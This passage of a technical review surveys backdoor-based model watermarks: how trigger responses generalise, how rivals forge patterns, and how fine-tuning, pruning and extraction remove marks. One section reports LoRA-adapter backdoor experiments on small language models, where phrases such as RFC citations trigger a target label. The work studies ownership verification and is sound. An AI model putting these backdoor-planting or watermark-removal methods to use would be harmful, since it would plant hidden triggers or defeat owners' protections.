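| GTSRB, usual training | 97.57% | 94.52% | 1,000, 638, 1,000 | 87%, 83%, 90% |
| GTSRB, min-max training | 93.89% | 90.17% | 428, 100, 86 | 100%, 85%, 100% |

The response became much narrower on CIFAR-10, where most of the effective patterns had been far from the square. On GTSRB, the usual training had already produced a fairly narrow response, so the breadth depends on the task as well as the pattern.

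These counts make the method look somewhat better than it is. Ya and colleagues tuned the search separately for each network, and in one tool the penalty on pattern size was more than a thousand times heavier for the min-max networks, which pushes the search towards small patterns. Their definition of "effective" also excludes patterns that often trigger the target label. In their examples from the min-max GTSRB network, the patterns classed as ineffective don't touch the true square at all, yet photographs carrying them still received the target label 57% to 60% of the time. That is far above chance for 43 kinds of traffic sign, and a claimant could easily present it as evidence of ownership.

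On both datasets, the min-max network made about two and a half times as many errors on ordinary images as the usual one. That doesn't matter to Ya and colleagues, whose networks exist only to grade saliency methods, but it would matter to an owner with a product to sell. Ya and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the method's resemblance to adversarial training, which hardens a network against optimised patterns in general and usually lowers accuracy. A larger stamp may reduce the loss. With a square of 5 by 5 pixels instead of 3 by 3, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.81%, and every effective pattern that the search found was still close to the square.

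### One phrase spreads and another doesn't

The choice of trigger also affects how broadly the watermark responds. This is easy to see in language models because a reader can tell how two phrases are related. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. The adapters sorted prompts into two classes, and a few of the training prompts began with a trigger phrase and had the target label. The phrase cited one section of an RFC, a numbered document that sets out an internet standard. Lelle then put other phrases in front of new prompts and counted how often the adapters chose the target label.

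| Phrase in front of the prompt | 15 marked examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained citation | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards, with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

Training on one RFC citation taught the model to respond to almost any RFC. It did not learn the more abstract rule that a technical citation with a section number means the target label, although the trained phrase fitted that rule equally well. The broader response also took more marked examples to develop. With 20, the trained citation worked twice as often as other RFCs, and with 25 the gap had nearly closed. Lelle interprets this as the model first storing something close to the literal phrase and later learning the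 more compact feature. Nobody has confirmed this by examining the weights, and each column describes a single adapter.

Lelle's other trigger was a longer phrase, made mostly of common English words, saying that somebody had authorised the request. Across three adapters with 25 marked examples, the phrase produced the target response 72% to 90% of the time, and close variants produced it 58% to 70% of the time. No other kind of phrase got above 3%. In one adapter, replacing a verb or the code at the end of the phrase barely changed the hit rate, but writing the phrase in capitals cut it from 82% to 42%. The RFC trigger had worked equally well in capitals. Lelle suggests that the model can rely on "RFC" alone because it is a rare word, but has to recognise several words together when a phrase has no such word. This is still a guess because it is based on only two phrases.

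The same trigger phrase can also generalise differently in another model. Lelle repeated the RFC experiment with identical training data on Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size from another family. This model responded mainly to the first word of the citation, "per". In the adapters that had learned the trigger reliably, phrases beginning with "per" produced the target response about 90% of the time, and other phrases about 5%. Even the nonsense control "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" produced it 85% to 90% of the time, because the model splits "perfunctory" into pieces and the first is "per". An owner who had tested only other RFCs on the Qwen model would not have expected this. Such a watermark would usually misfire when a customer began a question with "per our agreement". An owner therefore has to measure how broadly the watermark responds on each model, using phrases that have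 nothing obvious in common with the trigger.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) showed that a network trained with a single pattern on some of its images can also respond to a family of patterns designed to match it, none of which appeared in training. With 0.5% of the training images marked, the family's average hit rate was at least 90% in all 25 combinations of five datasets and five network types. On CIFAR-10, with 1% marked, the training pattern had a hit rate of 99.5% and the matched family 97.1%. Unrelated patterns reached only 10.1%, which Feng and colleagues describe as close to chance. The response depended on whether a new pattern produced internal features like those of the training pattern, and looking similar was neither necessary nor enough.

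The results from Feng and colleagues and from Ya and colleagues are consistent if the range of patterns that trigger a watermark depends on how the patterns are chosen. A pattern picked without reference to the network will usually fail, but someone who searches for patterns that work may find a great many. An owner therefore has little reason to worry that customers will trigger an image watermark by accident with a random sticker, but good reason to doubt that the true pattern is the only one that works.

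### Errors that overall accuracy hides

A watermark can harm customers who never send its trigger. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested four published schemes on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Unlike Ya and colleagues, they also tested unmarked networks. They searched for a single small change, covering less than 0.5% of the pixels, that would make a network misclassify as many pictures as possible. They used no information about the watermark in this search.

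| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Pictures misread after the small change |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 98.32% | 2.44% |
| Entangled watermark | 95.92% | 83.20% |
| Watermark with randomised smoothing | 97.24% | 71.04% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.92% | 67.08% |
| Margin-based watermark | 89.80% | 12.28% |
| Scheme of Zhu and colleagues | 98.00% | 2.52% |

For three of the four published schemes, the watermark made the network about 30 times easier to fool. This strengthens the case that the watermark itself makes the network respond to more inputs, since Zhu and colleagues used one of the same search tools as Ya and colleagues and found hardly anything on unmarked networks. However, they used different pictures and strictly limited the number of changed pixels, so their result doesn't show how many of the 1,000 patterns on CIFAR-10 were due to the watermark. With the entangled watermark,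 many of the errors fell into the owner's target class, even though the search did not aim at any particular class.

The margin-based watermark did better, but storing its random labels can still disturb the network's answers to other pictures. Its triggers are pictures with random wrong labels, like a memorised key, and it trains the network to keep those labels when the pictures change slightly. That extra training makes the network look harder to fool. When Zhu and colleagues gave an unmarked network comparable training, it was consistently harder to fool than the watermarked one. They also recovered a pattern from the mislabelled pictures that confused the network far more than random noise did.

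Some of the damage affects ordinary pictures. Zhu and colleagues built a deliberately crude watermark for CIFAR-100 by relabelling unmodified pictures from one class as another and training on them very often. In the extreme case the network learned to mislabel the whole class, but its overall accuracy fell by only about one point because each class is a hundredth of the test set. Owners usually report only overall accuracy. The 0.34-point drop that Adi and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100 could be a slight loss across all classes or a loss of a third of the pictures in one class. Per-class accuracy would show which.

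Real watermarking schemes also cause errors of this kind. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies its CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, but accuracy was 88.46% for the network with the margin-based watermark and 95.31% for the one with MEA-Defender. Zhu and colleagues argue that these errors are a large part of why such watermarks pass to copies trained on the network's answers, so an owner who removes the errors may also weaken the watermark.

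Their own scheme avoids the problem much as the domain watermark does, by teaching correct answers. They generate pictures that clearly belong to a class but fool an ordinary classifier, and train the network to label them correctly. After the small change, this network misread almost exactly as many pictures as an unmarked one. Training a network to label difficult pictures correctly can affect how it labels other pictures without doing harm, and may even help, whereas training it to label certain pictures as airplanes causes mistakes when the effect spreads.

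### Somebody else's pattern

If many patterns produce the target response, the owner's pattern no longer distinguishes the owner from anyone else. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, tested how this affects ownership claims over public datasets. The owner marks a dataset and later tests whether a suspect model was trained on it. The accused party then presents a different pattern that supports a rival ownership claim just as well.

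They tried this with six kinds of watermark, on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, with two types of network. The counterfeit patterns looked clearly different from the true ones, yet in most cases both had hit rates close to 100%. The true pattern's hit rate was never more than 1.2 points higher than the counterfeit's. The counterfeit's largest lead was 86.9% to 81.0%, on an ImageNet network whose mark was a semi-transparent line. Statistical tests on the networks' probabilities accepted both patterns on networks trained with the marked data and neither on clean networks. Tests that used only the labels mostly gave the same results, but they accepted neither pattern on that ImageNet network, despite the high hit rates.

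Li, Liu and colleagues also give a short proof that this is unavoidable for a test that looks only at answers. Such a test computes

$$T=g\big(f(S(x_1)),\dots,f(S(x_n))\big)$$

from the suspect model's answers $f$ to $n$ stamped pictures. If two patterns lead to the same distribution of answers, then $T$ has the same distribution for both, whatever the function $g$ is. This follows almost directly from the definition. The experiments carry the real weight, because they show that such pairs of patterns exist and that somebody can find them.

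A network that passes the test with both the owner's pattern and the counterfeit has still very probably trained on marked data, because clean networks passed with neither. But the counterfeit puts in doubt whose mark it was, and the network's answers alone can't settle that. The owner needs evidence from outside the model, such as a dated commitment to the pattern made before the dispute.

This result applies to model ownership with some caution. In a dataset dispute, the accused party has the marked images and can study them, but someone who copies a model normally doesn't have its trigger set. Keeping the trigger set secret may not protect the owner much, because Ya and colleagues found their counterfeit patterns without using the true one. Min-max training narrows the watermark's response, which should make counterfeits harder to find, but nobody has tested this kind of dispute on a network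 trained that way.

### When the verifier does the learning

The test for a watermark can also respond too widely, as the networks in all of these cases do. Some schemes train a classifier to recognise the watermark's response instead of reading the suspect model's answers directly. *StealthMark*, for example, uses a separate detector. The classifier learns from examples, so it can overfit like any other network.

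The classifier head in GuardVLA, a watermarking scheme from 2026, can give a positive result without a watermark. In an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, the head alone scored 98% on a clean model, meaning one with no watermark. One likely reason is that a stamp, like a hat or a shadow, leaves some trace in the internal features of any network that processes the picture. A classifier trained to separate stamped pictures from unstamped ones can learn to spot that trace, even if the network never learned a special response to the stamp.

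A high score on the watermarked model would then be weak evidence of ownership. Held-out queries wouldn't reveal the problem, because a classifier that detects the stamp will detect it on new pictures too. The owner needs to measure how independent models score under the whole procedure. One way is to fix the classifier before the test and run it on independent models. If the procedure instead fits a new classifier to each suspect model, the owner has to fit one to each independent model with the same data and effort. If independent models also score 98%, the verifier has learned to recognise the owner's stamp, and the test gives no evidence of where the suspect model came from.

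## Whether the watermark survives fine-tuning, pruning and imitation

Nearly all the hit rates so far were measured on the owner's unmodified network. A suspect model is more likely to be a modified version or an imitation, and it may lack the watermark even if the watermark works on new photographs in the original. When a copier has the weights, a learned rule outlasts a memorised list only in some cases, even though the rule doesn't depend on remembering particular pictures. When a copier has only the original network's answers, the imitation often lacks the watermark, even if the original applied the rule to almost every new photograph.

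### Further training on copied weights

Adi and colleagues tried to remove their watermark of a hundred abstract pictures with four kinds of fine-tuning. They retrained either the whole network or only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. In each case, they started from either the existing last layer or one reset to random numbers.

| Procedure | Last layer at the start | Weights that change |
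|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the last layer | Kept | Last layer |
| Fine-tune all layers | Kept | All |
| Re-train the last layer | Random | Last layer |
| Re-train all layers | Random | All |

The copier had as many training examples and passes over the data as the owner had used. But the fine-tuning ran at the low learning rate used at the end of the original training, so each step changed the weights only a little.

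Networks trained on the abstract pictures from the start kept roughly the same hit rate after all four procedures, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks that learned the pictures only after their ordinary training did no better and sometimes much worse. On CIFAR-100, their hit rate fell sharply when the copier replaced the last layer and retrained all the layers. Both kinds of network started at 100%, so a perfect initial hit rate doesn't show how well a watermark will survive these procedures.

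A watermark that a thief adds to a stolen network is less likely to survive fine-tuning than the owner's, because it is added later. Adi and colleagues trained a watermarked network on a second set of 100 watermark images and then fine-tuned it. The network's accuracy on the second set dropped sharply, while the original watermark survived.

The copier may also want the network for a different task. After 20 training passes over STL-10, another photo dataset, the CIFAR-10 network still gave the target response to 72% of its triggers and the CIFAR-100 network to 62%. A network moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 did so for only 24%, though chance with 1,000 classes would be 0.1%. Adi and colleagues measured this after putting the original last layer back, because the new task has different classes. An owner would need access to the suspect model's weights to do the same.

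### Which triggers last

Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 11 watermarking schemes against stronger attacks. Their copier had the stolen weights and half of the test images, and used the stolen network to label more pictures from another collection. Fine-tuning ran for ten passes.

The table gives hit rates for four kinds of trigger, all of which started at 100%. In the last two columns, the copier also knew which kind of trigger the owner had used and tried to imitate it.

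| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-10, with imitated triggers | GTSRB, with imitated triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word printed on photographs, one label | 24.5% | 0.4% | 26.9% | 54.0% |
| Noise added to photographs, one label | 99.1% | 84.5% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 99.1% | 100% | 17.3% | 99.8% |
| Abstract pictures, random labels | 60% | 51% | 54% | 83% |

A printed word is the clearest example of a watermark that generalises to new photographs, but it survived plain fine-tuning worst. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is because a photograph with a word on it shares most of its features with ordinary photographs. Further training on ordinary photographs of cars therefore also affects the network's response to a car with "TEST" on it. Unrelated pictures share few features with the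 new training data, so fine-tuning mostly leaves the network's response to them unchanged.

The memorised key fell between these extremes, and Lee's 60% on CIFAR-10 is well below what Adi and colleagues found. The two experiments used different learning rates and data, and either difference might explain the gap.

The ranking of the watermarks changes when the copier imitates the triggers. Lee and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to redraw its input, to produce pictures that resembled the owner's triggers and that the stolen network assigned to a chosen class. They repeated this for every class, since the copier doesn't know which one the triggers are meant to produce, then gave the pictures random other labels and fine-tuned the network on them. This nearly wiped out the noise watermark on both collections. The watermark based on unrelated pictures seemed to survive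 on GTSRB, but its hit rate fell to 0% once the copier left out the extra pictures that the stolen network had labelled. Fine-tuning on those labels had probably preserved the old response.

Unlearning hardly weakened the watermark made of abstract pictures with random labels on CIFAR-10, and on GTSRB the watermark survived better than under plain fine-tuning. A new abstract picture gives no information about the labels of the owner's hundred pictures, so unlearning it does little damage. When triggers follow a rule, the copier can make new ones for the same reason the owner can. The word triggers also survived, but only because the autoencoder generated them badly.

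Ngo and colleagues come closest to directly comparing a rule with a list. Using CIFAR-10, five training schemes and two types of network, they gave 200 triggers either the single label "airplane" or a variety of labels, then fine-tuned on data kept out of the original training. The hit rate fell under every scheme, and no scheme was consistently best. The single label lasted better in most cases, though the difference was hard to see on ResNet-18 and clearer on ViT-S, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Ngo and colleagues suggest that several labels take up more of the network's capacity and leave fewer examples for each label.

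A low hit rate after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that the network has lost its response to the triggers. Ngo and colleagues took fine-tuned networks and trained them for 30 more passes on the owner's original data, without any triggers. Where the fine-tuning had been gentle, much of the watermark came back for triggers made from noise, unrelated pictures or photographs with small adversarial changes, and the hit rate sometimes reached 100%. Triggers marked with a printed word recovered least, and their hit rate sometimes fell further. The researchers' explanation is that mild fine-tuning leaves the weights near a setting that suited both the task and the triggers, and training on the original data moves them back towards it.

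To use this as evidence, the owner would need a service that lets customers fine-tune its model, or a neutral party to do the retraining. Ngo and colleagues argue that only a watermarked network would recover in this way, but they report no retraining of independent models. The owner would also need to know how often such models recover.

### Pruning

Deleting small weights damages watermarks much less. Lee and colleagues removed the smallest 5% to 80% of weights in the fully connected layers, then chose the setting that damaged the watermark most while lowering accuracy by less than 5 points. All four kinds of trigger in the table above kept a 100% hit rate on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Only two of the study's 55 networks had a hit rate below 40%.

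A copier can also prune more selectively. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to do this in *On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks*. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that ordinary pictures activate least, then fine-tunes the rest. Adversarial neuron pruning disturbs each neuron and removes those whose disturbance does the most damage. In a 2026 revision, they compare these attacks by detection rate instead of hit rate. They train 20 watermarked and 20 clean networks, set a threshold that at most one clean network passes, and count how many attacked networks still pass it.

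On CIFAR-10, the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues passed in 100% of cases after fine-pruning and 95% after adversarial pruning of a fifth of the neurons. For the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, which uses one label for all triggers, the figures were 100% and 0%. This may be because a single learned response depends on a few sensitive neurons that adversarial pruning can find, while a list of unrelated exceptions is more spread out. The CIFAR-100 results can't test this guess, because the same pruning left even the network with Hu's own watermark at 14.9% accuracy, too low to be useful to a thief.

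Fine-tuning that started at a high learning rate, which was then lowered, damaged the memorised key more than either form of pruning did. Only 20% of the networks watermarked with abstract pictures still passed verification on CIFAR-10.

### Why a copy trained on answers can lose the mark

A copy made by extraction can learn the watermark only from the original model's answers. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can fail, using a network small enough to work through by hand.

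Its input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The task is to answer 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner's watermark is that the network also answers 1 whenever $x_2=-1$, a value that never occurs in normal use. The owner's network computes

$$y=\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+2-1\big)$$

where $R$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. The answer is 1 if the number inside $\sigma$ is above zero.

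For ordinary inputs, $R(x_2)$ is just $x_2$ and $R(x_2+2)$ is $x_2+2$. The number inside $\sigma$ becomes

$$x_1+2x_2-(x_2+2)+1=x_1+x_2-1$$

which is exactly the task. When $x_2=-1$, the term $2R(x_2)$ vanishes and $R(x_2+2)$ equals 1, so the number inside $\sigma$ is $x_1$. That is above zero for any positive $x_1$, and the network answers 1 as the owner intended.

The copier queries this network with ordinary inputs and trains a copy on the answers. The result is

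$$y=\sigma\big(0.96\,R(x_1)+0.54\,R(x_2)+0.54\,R(x_2)-1\big)$$

On ordinary inputs this is $0.96x_1+1.08x_2-1$, which is very close to the original. At $x_2=-1$ both $R(x_2)$ terms are zero, and the number inside $\sigma$ is at most $0.96-1=-0.04$, so the copy outputs 0 and the watermark is gone.

On ordinary inputs, the watermarked network gives exactly the same answers as an unmarked one, so no number of queries on those inputs could teach the copy how the watermarked network behaves when $x_2=-1$. The copier didn't need to know about the watermark or do anything to remove it.

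In real networks, training tends to use different neurons for the ordinary task and the watermark. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and stamped some of the digits with a small white square. The stamped digits activated different neurons from the ordinary ones, and fewer of them. In *DeepTracer* (2025), Yang, Chen and colleagues saw the same separation in a larger network with abstract pictures as triggers. Ordinary queries then barely activate the watermark's neurons, and the answers reveal little about it. But a copy can lose the watermark even when the two tasks share neurons. In the toy network, the neuron $R(x_2+2)$ serves both the task and the watermark, and the copy still doesn't learn the owner's response.

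### Entangling the mark with the task

Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to represent its triggers in the same way as genuine examples of the target class. Suppose the owner stamps a square on handwritten 3s and labels them "5". Ordinary training puts the stamped 3s in a separate cluster labelled "5". Entangled training mixes them with the real 5s, so a copy that learns to recognise 5s may also learn the features that respond to the stamp.

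To measure how mixed two groups are, they use the soft nearest neighbour loss. For $N$ examples with internal representations $x_i$ and group labels $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{SNNL}(X,Y,T)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

The fraction is the share of an example's near neighbours that belong to its own group, with closer neighbours counting for more. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. If the stamped 3s and the real 5s form separate clusters, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss close to 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and the loss about 0.69. Most uses of a loss try to make it small, but here the owner wants it large, so it enters the training objective with a minus sign:

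$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}(X,Y)-\kappa\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{SNNL}\big([X_w^{(l)},X_{c_T}^{(l)}],Y',T^{(l)}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The sum runs over the network's layers. $X_w$ contains the triggers, $X_{c_T}$ contains genuine examples of the target class, and $Y'$ indicates which group each example belongs to. The weight $\kappa$ sets how strongly training mixes the two groups.

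The owner first picks a source class and a target class and puts the stamp where it most affects the mixing. The owner can then make small changes to the pictures so that an unmarked network is less likely to give the target response. Training alternates between a few batches of ordinary data with $\kappa=0$ and one mixed batch of triggers and genuine target-class examples with $\kappa>0$. Training also adjusts the temperatures automatically. On Fashion-MNIST, extraction could remove the watermark if there were more than three ordinary batches per mixed batch, and accuracy dropped significantly if there was less than one.

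To test this, Jia and colleagues gave the copier the original training data without its labels, and told it the network's design. The copier had the watermarked network label the data, then trained a new network on the result. The hit rates below have the background rate subtracted. The "ordinary" watermark uses the same kind of trigger without the mixing term. The last column compares the accuracy of the two original networks.

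| Dataset | Ordinary watermark, copy | Entangled, original | Entangled, copy | Accuracy lost by entangling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.31% | 99.90% | 65.68% | 0.12 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.96% | 87.83% | 58.10% | 0.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 5.68% | 94.24% | 24.63% | 3.31 |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 3.55% | 96.49% | 41.65% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.83% | 25.74% | 18.74% | 0.41 |
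| CIFAR-100 | 8.31% | 67.87% | 21.55% | 0.26 |

On MNIST, the ordinary watermark had a hit rate of 99.98% in the original model and almost zero in the copy. Entangling the watermark raised the copy's hit rate to about two thirds, above the 60% upper end of the range given in the paper's text.

The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker than the comparison with the baseline suggests. The original network had barely learned the watermark, and the results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 12.3 points for the copies with an entangled watermark and 14.2 for the baseline copies, both larger than the 11-point difference between the two groups. Jia and colleagues found it hard to entangle stamped photographs in residual networks such as ResNet-18, where shortcuts carry each layer's input past it, so for those networks they used triggers from another dataset, such as street-number photographs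 for CIFAR-10.

### Removing an entangled mark

Entangling should make pruning less effective, because ordinary pictures also activate the neurons that hold the watermark. When Jia and colleagues pruned the extracted copies, bringing the hit rate below 20% lowered accuracy by more than 40 points. With fine-pruning, the hit rate stayed around 20% even in the copier's best case, with half the neurons removed. But the copier fine-tuned on data labelled by the watermarked original, which may have reinforced the watermark. A copier with correctly labelled data might remove it more effectively.

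Someone who knows the method can also try to reverse it by guessing the two classes and training the copy to keep their representations apart. In the tests, the copier also had the stamp or the outside dataset that the owner used. On Fashion-MNIST, this attack cut the copy's hit rate from 48.8% to 22.8% with a wrong guess and to 6.3% with the right one. On MNIST, the hit rate fell from 41.6% to 30.1% with a wrong guess and to 0.1% with the right one. Ten classes give 90 possible ordered pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that trying them all would take more effort than the theft is worth.

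Entangling protects copied weights less well. In Lee and colleagues' plain fine-tuning test, an entangled watermark fell from 81.3% to 27.3% on GTSRB, far below the result for unrelated pictures, but stayed at 99.8% on MNIST.

Other groups have since trained entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10, with very different results. In this table, the background rate has been subtracted only in the first row.

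| Experiment | Change in accuracy | Hit rate, original | Hit rate, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | −0.4 points | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | +3.1 | 15.5% | 52.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | −4.1 | 19.4% | 1.0% to 79.8% |
| Ngo and colleagues | about −5.7 | 100% | 8.5% to 69% |

Accuracy fell only slightly in the first row, but the network had hardly learned the watermark. When Ngo and colleagues trained a watermark to a hit rate of 100%, accuracy fell by nearly 6 points. Their copies then had hit rates of 65% to 69% for noise, unrelated pictures and adversarial changes, but only 8.5% for a printed word. Without entangling, copies of the same network type had hit rates of 0% for noise and 18% for unrelated pictures. Retraining on the owner's data, which had restored watermarks after fine-tuning, did not restore them in the copies.

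Some copies in the second and third rows had higher hit rates than the network they learned from, which is odd because a copy can hardly inherit more than the original had. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the copies with hit rates above 70% were only 52% to 54% accurate on ordinary photographs, so some of their hits were probably mistakes that happened to fall in the target class. An accurate independent model would make fewer such mistakes, so using one as the baseline would underestimate the background rate. A fairer baseline would be copies of an unmarked network, made in the same way and about as inaccurate.

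### Triggers made from the task itself

Later designs mostly keep the idea that the watermark and the task should share features, but look for better triggers. Margin-based watermarking instead tries to make a memorised key more robust. Training pushes the boundaries between classes away from the mislabelled images that serve as triggers. A copy reproduces those boundaries only roughly, so a trigger farther from them is more likely to keep its assigned label.

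MEA-Defender builds each trigger from pictures of two ordinary classes, and Yang and colleagues extend this to four. They shrink four pictures to a quarter of their size, put them together in one frame, and give every such collage the same label. A clustering step picks four classes that are spread across the whole task, and the label is the class to which an unmarked network gives the lowest probability for these collages. They also add a loss term that pulls every example, trigger or not, towards the average of its labelled class, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the two at the network's last layer. A second term pushes examples away from the averages of other classes when they come too close.

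They compared their method with earlier ones on copies made by querying the model with public images instead of its training data. For each query, the copier received either the full class probabilities or only the top label. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

| Watermark | Change in original's accuracy | Background rate | Copy, from probabilities | Copy, from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed word | +0.6 points | 6.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
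| Abstract pictures | −0.4 | 9.7% | 43.8% | 25.2% |
| Unrelated pictures | −0.8 | 18.6% | 56.9% | 47.2% |
| Entangled | −4.1 | 0.9% | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| Margin-based | +3.7 | 10.2% | 21.8% | 18.1% |
| MEA-Defender | −0.8 | 2.0% | 92.2% | 36.2% |
| DeepTracer | +0.3 | 0.0% | 98.8% | 74.7% |

The margin-based method's extra room gives only a small advantage here, about 8 to 12 points above the background rate. On CIFAR-100 the copies' hit rates were 5.1% and 1.3%, and the original lost 10.4 points of accuracy. The entangled watermark also did badly when the copier didn't use the owner's training data. On Fashion-MNIST, its hit rate in copies was 57% to 64% under another attack, which alters a few genuine training images to make more queries, but 0% when the copier used public images.

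The abstract and unrelated pictures passed to copies better than the toy network would suggest. The toy network argument assumes that the copier sends only inputs typical of the task, but public images include many that aren't. If a network has learned to label strange pictures "airplane", a copier who sends strange pictures will collect that response without noticing. In the extraction test by Lee and colleagues, whose queries included images from outside the task, unrelated pictures kept a hit rate of 95.3% on CIFAR-10. Ngo and colleagues queried only with the original training images, and the figure was 18%. This fits the explanation, but the two studies differ in other ways and nobody has isolated the effect of the queries.

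The collages are the best evidence so far that a copy can learn a response it was never shown. Most of the effect came from the choice of trigger. Copies had a hit rate of 82.3% with the ordinary watermark loss alone, and the two extra terms raised it to 94.6%. Yang and colleagues gained the last few points by making a trial copy of their own network and keeping only the collages that worked on it and failed on a clean network. The copies also kept the watermark when their weights were stored at 4 bits, with a hit rate of 99.4%. At 3 bits, the CIFAR-10 copy was only 12% accurate.

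The method is less reliable on CIFAR-100, a harder task. Copies made from public images had a watermark hit rate of 100%, but copies made from a few genuine training images reached only 37.3% when trained on the model's probabilities and 31.5% when trained on its labels. Yang and colleagues also report hit rates of 97% to 100% on CIFAR-10 when the copier had no real images and generated the queries. Those copies were at most 26% accurate, so the results reveal little about thefts an owner would want to pursue.

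### Hiding the mark in the probabilities

Hu and colleagues give a more general account of why the choice of trigger matters. They describe watermark training as choosing internal features $s$ that maximise

$$I\big(s(X);Y\big)+\delta\,I\big(s(X_W);Y_W\big)$$

$I$ is mutual information, $X$ and $Y$ are the ordinary inputs and labels, and $X_W$ and $Y_W$ are the triggers and their target responses. An attacker wants to make the second term small and keep the first large. If the triggers have nothing in common with ordinary inputs, the attacker can do both, because no feature contributes to both terms. With the right amount of overlap, removing the watermark also damages performance on the task. In the first version of the method, the triggers are ordinary photographs that the owner has rotated or recoloured.

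Overlap can cause errors on ordinary inputs when the target response is a class label. A label chosen from ten classes can carry at most 3.3 bits, and the network needs that label to give the correct answer. If a trigger looks like an ordinary car, a network that classifies it as an airplane will probably misclassify some real cars too. Zhu and colleagues found such errors in margin-based networks and in MEA-Defender.

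In the 2026 revision, Hu and colleagues leave the label unchanged and put the watermark in the probabilities of the other classes. A secret key sorts the classes into two groups. For each trigger, the network learns to give one group a higher average probability, and the owner checks which group has the higher average. An independent model matches the expected group about 50% of the time, which is the background rate.

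They tested this on copiers who also had some correct labels of their own. Distillation of this kind trains the copy $f^\star$ on

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f^\star(X),Y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}\Big(\sigma\big(f^\star(X)/\tau\big),\sigma\big(f(X)/\tau\big)\Big)$$

The first term trains the copy to predict the correct labels $Y$, and the second trains it to match the original's probabilities, which a higher $\tau$ makes more even. The function $\sigma$ turns class scores into probabilities. The copier had a fifth of the original training data. All 20 copies passed the ownership test on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs, and the watermark lowered the original's accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, 80% of copies passed with entangled watermarks, 20% with abstract pictures and 100% with MEA-Defender. MEA-Defender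 lowered the original's accuracy by 17.7 points, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured a drop of only 0.8 points, so figures for a rival's method depend heavily on who trains it.

This design requires the suspect service to return probabilities. Hu and colleagues found that the three highest were enough for strong results on CIFAR-100, but many services return only a label. A copier can also train on labels alone, which on CIFAR-100 reduced the share of copies that passed to 55% and lowered the copies' accuracy from 75.6% to 52.5%.

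## How language models learn a token watermark

A language model can carry a watermark in everything it writes, whereas an image classifier can carry one only in its answers to particular pictures. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The owner can use a secret key to choose certain tokens and make them slightly more likely. Readers don't notice this bias, called a token watermark, but somebody with the key can count the favoured tokens and find more of them than unwatermarked text would contain. Every prompt then serves as a trigger input, and the target response is a tendency in the wording instead of a fixed answer.

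A small program usually adds the bias by adjusting the probabilities just before the model picks each token. This is enough for a company that only lets people use its model through an interface. If the owner publishes the weights, anybody who runs them can leave the program out, so the owner has to train the bias into the weights. The network may then learn a rule for the bias or only memorise examples of it.

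### Green lists

The best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, depends on the last $k$ tokens of the text so far, called the watermark's context window. Suppose $k=1$ and the text ends in "the old". A hash function turns "old" and the key into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token and key. That number determines which tokens, making up a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, go on the "green list" for "old". The program adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token, and the model picks its next token as usual. If it picks "bridge", hashing "bridge" with the key produces a new, unrelated list.

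The adjusted probabilities are

$$p_w=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+\delta\, g)$$

where $p$ holds the model's own probabilities, $g$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest, and the softmax function rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. If the green tokens had a combined probability of $G$ before, they now have

$$\frac{G\,e^{\delta}}{G\,e^{\delta}+1-G}$$

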